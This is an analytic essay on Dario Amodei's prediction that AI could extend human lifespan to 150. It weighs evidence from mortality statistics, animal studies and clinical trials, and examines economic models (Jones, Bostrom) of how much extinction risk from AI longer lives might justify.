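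It is unclear whether b can change much. Christensen (2023), in *BIODEMOGRAPHY OF AGING, CELEBRATING JAMES W. VAUPEL, PHD*, describes the biologist Susan Alberts's comparisons of several primate populations, which suggest that life expectancy can keep improving but that the rate of aging probably cannot be slowed. However, the comparisons cover natural differences between populations, and a drug or gene therapy might have effects that do not occur naturally.

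### What animals show

Amodei's claim that drugs extend maximum lifespan in rats by 25 to 50% is roughly right at its lower end, although the best-documented results come from mice. In 2025, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that giving mice rapamycin and trametinib from early adulthood raised median lifespan by about 35% in females and 27% in males, and maximum lifespan by about 32% and 26%. Genetic changes can extend lifespan further. The longest-lived laboratory mouse on record, which had no working growth hormone receptor, died about a week before turning five, while ordinary laboratory mice live for two to three years.

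If the two-drug result carried over fully to people, a 35% gain would raise an average lifespan of 79 years to about 107, and a 32% gain would raise the maximum from 122 to about 161. This animal evidence gives some support to the idea that a few people could live to 150. An average of 150 would need a gain of 90%, well beyond what any drug has achieved in mice.

The effects will probably be smaller in humans. Rapamycin and trametinib both suppress tumors, and cancer kills most laboratory mice but causes only about a quarter of deaths in rich countries. Life-extending interventions also tend to have smaller effects in longer-lived species. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Cutting calories can extend a mouse's life by up to about 40%, but only one of two long studies in rhesus monkeys found that it extended life.

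Mair's account of why eating less slows aging may explain why the effect would be smaller in humans than in mice. When food is scarce, some animals put their energy into maintaining their bodies instead of reproducing, so that they can outlive the famine. A year-long famine takes up a large part of a mouse's life but a small part of a human's, so humans had less to gain from evolving a large response. Although De Grey is optimistic about aging in general, he has used this argument to predict that calorie restriction would add only two or three years to human life.

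In *Extending maximal human lifespan*, a chapter of lecture notes from the Weizmann Institute, the biologist Uri Alon suggests that humans may already be near the maximum lifespan for a primate. In his mathematical model of aging, the body produces damaged cells faster and faster with age until it can no longer clear them. If people's natural rates of producing or clearing these cells differed by more than a few percent, some people would already live to 140. Nobody does, so there is probably no common gene variant whose effect drug developers could copy.

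Giant tortoises can live more than 200 years, and so can bowhead whales, as Hawks points out in *Will humans start living to 150 soon?* The whale is a better example than the turtles Amodei cites because it is a warm-blooded mammal. But whales and tortoises evolved their long lives over millions of years, through changes that shape the body from the embryo onward. Their lifespans are good evidence that an animal's body can last 150 years, but much weaker evidence that a treatment could make an adult human live that long.

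### Trials in people

Human trials have so far had much more modest goals than extending the maximum lifespan. The PEARL trial gave healthy older adults a weekly dose of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The results, published in 2025, showed no significant effect on the trial's main measure, deep abdominal fat, although women on the higher dose gained some lean mass and reported less pain. TAME, a proposed trial of the diabetes drug metformin, would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years to see whether the drug delays several diseases of old age at once. Its organizers proposed it about a decade ago and had not raised all the money by 2025.

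Senolytics are drugs that kill senescent cells, which have stopped dividing and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. Alon is cautiously optimistic about them because senescent cells, unlike cancer cells, do not multiply and evolve resistance. But one of the drugs he describes, Unity Biotechnology's UBX1325 for eye disease, missed its main goal in a 2025 trial, and the company closed that year.

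Partial reprogramming comes closest to the repair that older people would need. Researchers briefly switch on some of the genes that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell, and try to stop before the cell loses its identity or becomes cancerous. In mice that were already very old, this extended lifespan by about 9%, according to Alon's notes. In January 2026, US regulators cleared Life Biosciences for the first human trial, in people with damage to the optic nerve. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and doctors can treat it separately from the rest of the body. For the same reason, success there would not show that the method could safely rejuvenate a whole person. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a cancer cell biologist, expresses doubt that it could do so without serious side effects.

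### Longevity escape velocity

Longevity escape velocity, which Amodei thinks might follow a lifespan of 150, requires medicine to add more than one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. The idea goes back to de Grey's *Escape Velocity* (2004). Prominent biologists, including David Sinclair, were then arguing that medicine could extend human life by only about 30%. De Grey agreed with one of their opponents, the bioethicist Leon Kass, that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones. If a treatment gave a 60-year-old 20 more years, researchers could use that time to develop a better one.

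Under the Gompertz formula, a person's risk of death normally rises by about 9% a year. If medical progress cut the risk at every age by 9% a year, the two effects would cancel out. A 60-year-old whose risk stayed at its current 0.9% a year would live another 110 years on average.

Progress has been much slower than that. Swedish women's risk of dying at age 85 took 68 years to fall from 17% to 7%, a decline of about 1.3% a year. Ten times that pace would be 13% a year, which is above the threshold. So if AI made death rates fall ten times as fast, escape velocity could begin long before anyone lived to 150, the reverse of the order Amodei describes.

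But ten years at 13% would add only about 14 years of life. To keep people alive for as long as they wanted, AI would have to sustain nearly that pace for many decades after the compressed century. It would also have to deal with forms of damage that no doctor has seen, because nobody has lived long enough to develop them. Death rates would have to fall at the very oldest ages too, and Vaupel and colleagues found little change in death rates after age 100.

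## How the prediction is used in arguments about AI's benefits and risks

Amodei presents longer lives and cured diseases as reasons to take AI's dangers seriously. In his 2024 essay, he writes that he focuses on risks because they are the only obstacle to a very good future for humanity. He also thinks that fear is not enough to motivate people and that they need something to fight for. Looking back in January 2026, he wrote that both those who want to speed AI up and those who campaign for AI safety seemed to have failed to give people something to fight for.

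Amodei still talks more about risks than benefits because he thinks market forces will produce the technology and many of its benefits whatever he says, while people's choices can greatly change the likelihood of a disaster. On this view, the prospect of living to 150 is an argument for safety work and not a special reason to hurry. He also talks less about benefits because he worries about sounding like a propagandist. He thinks it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", which means promoting something you have a financial stake in.

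By 2026 Amodei also saw longer lives as a possible source of upheaval. *The Adolescence of Technology* lists a great increase in lifespan among the changes that could follow if a century of medical progress arrived in a few years. Amodei hopes these changes will be good but sees a risk that they will go very wrong. His example is that efforts to make people smarter might also make them unstable or power-seeking. He does not say what harm longer lives could do, but one possibility is that dictators would stay in power longer.

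Amodei's argument against stopping AI development is that a halt would not work, and it does not rely on the lifespan forecast. He says other companies would build the technology nearly as fast, and authoritarian countries would continue even if every democracy stopped. He wants democracies to deny those countries advanced chips and to use the few years gained to develop AI more carefully.

### The promise to investors

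In November 2026 Anthropic used the medical part of the forecast to sell shares. Constantin (2026) reports in *Doctors push back on Amodei’s claim AI will end cancer* that Amodei linked safety to his promise to make four major diseases "relics of the past", saying in a video for investors that the company that got the risks right would have society's trust. Anthropic's seven co-founders also wrote in a letter to investors that AI might cure rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases.

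According to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*, Anthropic has to show its new shareholders that it can keep growing and make money, and disease research is part of its plan. In their letter, the founders describe work with drug companies on everything from discovery to clinical trials, and estimate that Anthropic's tools can cut the time it takes to write a trial report from months to minutes. Faster reports are useful, but they don't shorten the trials themselves.

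The passages journalists quoted from the video and the letter mention diseases but not lifespan. Cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's together cause a little under half of all deaths in the United States. By the Gompertz formula, curing all three would add about seven years to life expectancy, while a lifespan of 150 would require adding about 70.

The smaller promise of curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years also met with strong objections. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible. Constantin reports that other doctors and a biotechnology executive also criticized Amodei's claim. No one can prove that future technology won't achieve this, but the slow pace of clinical trials supports Lauterbach's doubts.

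Amodei himself had written on X three months earlier, in August, that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. He thought talk of AI curing cancer had become a cliché that most people found deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026). An OpenAI employee replied that even cures might not be enough, because drug companies constantly produce advances and are still among the least trusted businesses. She expected people to also judge AI companies on prices, access, lobbying and who ends up with the power.

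### The cost of delay

Other writers use the prospect of longer lives to argue that AI could be worth a large risk of catastrophe. They reason that delaying AI would mean more people die before anti-aging treatments arrive.

A simple example shows how strong this argument can look. Suppose a 40-year-old would normally die at 80 but would live to 150 if AI succeeded. AI also has a probability p of killing everyone immediately. The gamble increases the person's expected remaining years if:

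(1 − p) × 110 > 40, or p < 1 − 40/110 ≈ 64%

By this measure, the 40-year-old should accept any risk of death below 64%.

Charles Jones, the economist behind the "weak links" argument, built a fuller model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI would raise consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but would carry a one-time risk of human extinction. In the model, 1% of people die each year without AI, which implies a life expectancy of 100. If AI halves that rate, life expectancy doubles to 200. Jones discounts the future by an effective 1% a year and values a year of life at six times a person's annual consumption, or about $250,000 in the United States.

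The highest extinction risk worth accepting then depends on risk aversion, which in this model sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer:

| Risk aversion | AI only raises growth | AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones focuses on values above 1, as much of economics does. With a value of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, so a doubled life expectancy strengthens the case for AI far more than unlimited wealth does. A rich person gains little from further consumption, but additional years of life do not lose their value in this way. The effect of mortality alone is easy to calculate from the discount rate and the two death rates:

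1 − (1% + 0.5%) / (1% + 1%) = 25%

Jones assumes the halved death rate to see what would follow, so his results are not evidence that AI could achieve it.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), compares building AI far more capable than humans to having risky surgery for a fatal disease, since about 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom cites Amodei's essay on the prospect of anti-aging medicine but considers lifespans well beyond 150 years. He assumes that successful AI would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. The average person alive today has about 40 years left, so building the AI would raise their life expectancy if the risk of it killing them were below 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years, the limit would still be 33%.

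Bostrom then considers delaying the launch while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the wait that gives people the most expected years of life is about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases people would launch the AI at a risk of about 19%, because after that, waiting another year would lose more expected years to ordinary deaths than the extra safety would gain. With a lifespan closer to Amodei's, where success brought 110 more years instead of 1,400, the best wait from a 20% risk would be nearly five years, and the launch would come at a risk of about 12%.

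Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore suggests developing AI quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely. He also warns that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, since a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects. In *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the paper under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", which leaves out these cautions.

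### Objections to the gamble

Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short wait. It converts the 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% risk of dying each year. The actual death rate is roughly 0.75% of the world's population a year (170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year), because most people alive today are decades from death. With realistic death rates, the best wait in the 20% example would be nearly ten years instead of eight months, even with 1,400 years of life at stake.

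The model also includes only people already alive. A delay of a few years would do very little harm to later generations, while extinction would prevent them from existing. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for future generations if the delays made extinction less likely. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the paper's reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was examining one moral view without endorsing it as the whole truth, and that governments already care far more about living citizens than about people in the distant future. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

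Counting future generations does not always favor caution, because they would live longer too. In Jones's example, the same number of people are born every year and nobody discounts the future, so doubling everyone's lifespan would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%. But the example compares using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that his model leaves out safety research, and that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling.

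Waiting would do even less harm if safer technology could extend life first. Bostrom gives the example of people who are confident that aging will slow by 90% within five years without superintelligence. They could spend 50 years making AI safer and face less risk of dying in that time than people now face in ten. So if specialized AI tools for biology could deliver much of what Amodei predicts, that would be a reason to delay more powerful and dangerous systems. Amodei's doubts about slowing AI down also apply, since a long wait requires competing companies and countries to cooperate.

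The comparison with surgery also raises a question of consent. Patients choose their own operations, but whoever launched a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone, and people's interests differ. If success meant living to 150, a 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain expected years at any risk below 54%. For an 80-year-old with nine years left, the limit would be 87%. One commenter complained that Bostrom's analysis ignores the patient's preferences. Bostrom replied that a patient can use such an analysis and still make the final choice. That is a fair defense of the calculation, but nobody has a way to get the consent of eight billion people. Self-interest makes the problem worse. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to take greater risks than would be rational for humanity.

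Most people do not try to maximize their expected years of life. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even though the expected number of years is the same either way. Many also care more about the next decade than about a decade in the next century.

The 64% limit in the simple example also assumes that AI is certain to deliver a lifespan of 150 if it does not kill everyone. If the chance of this is only q, and the person otherwise still dies at 80, the condition becomes:

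p < 1 − 40 / (40 + 70q)

Changing these assumptions for the same 40-year-old gives very different limits:

| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk of death |
|---|---|
| Living to 150 is certain if AI succeeds | 64% |
| Certain, with the risk aversion Bostrom takes from health economics | 53% |
| Certain, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 28% |
| 50% chance of living to 150 | 47% |
| 10% chance of living to 150 | 15% |
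| 10% chance, with future years discounted by 3% a year | 4% |

Smaller gains in lifespan would raise the last three figures somewhat. But medicine would have to achieve a lot for someone who is already 40, so a limit near the bottom of the table is easier to defend than 64%.

### Public budgets and access

Amodei expects the medical advances to radically improve the finances of Social Security and Medicare, the American public programs for pensions and older people's health care, by changing the ratio of working-age to retired people. He adds that he has been told even an extra 0.5% of productivity growth a year would transform the programs' prospects, and that AI could bring much more.

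Longer lives improve that ratio only if people also retire much later. Someone who works from 22 to 67 and dies at 80 works about 3.5 years for each year of retirement. If they retired at the same age but lived to 150, they would work for 45 years and be retired for 83. Keeping the old ratio would mean working until about 121. Healthy centenarians might be willing to do this, but Amodei also expects AI to become so capable and cheap in the long run that the current economic system no longer makes sense. Pensions would then depend more on how governments taxed and shared the wealth AI produced than on the number of workers.

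Economists have estimated the value of much smaller gains. In a 2013 article in *Health Affairs*, Dana Goldman and colleagues calculated that slowing aging enough to add 2.2 years to American life expectancy would be worth about $7.1 trillion over 50 years, but would greatly increase spending on public benefits unless the government raised eligibility ages. In *Nature Aging* in 2021, Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair valued slower aging much more highly, at $38 trillion for the United States if it added one year to life expectancy and $367 trillion if it added ten. These estimates are based on what longer, healthier lives are worth to the people living them. Most of that value would never reach the government as tax, so slower aging could strain public budgets even if it were worth trillions of dollars.

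Amodei accepts that people will worry that life extension is "only for the rich". He is fairly optimistic about rich countries, where markets tend to make valuable technologies cheaper and voters can demand universal access. He gives the example of mobile phones, which began as a luxury and are now cheap. Medicine has a more mixed record. Many old drugs cost pennies, but the first CRISPR treatment had a list price of $2.2 million per patient in the United States. Anti-aging treatments would be more likely to become cheap if they were simple pills than if doctors had to repair each patient's cells.

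For the poorest countries, Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could arrive within 5 to 10 years if governments, charities and AI companies make a huge effort. The history of HIV treatment suggests this is ambitious. Effective drug combinations became available in rich countries in 1996, but only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them at the end of 2003. Large aid programs raised the number to nearly four million by the end of 2009, still little more than a third of those who needed treatment.

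Unequal access also weakens the argument for accepting a high risk. Bostrom reasons that poor people should generally prefer an earlier AI launch because they have less to lose and more to gain. But they would share the risk of extinction from the first day and might wait many years for the treatments that are meant to justify it.
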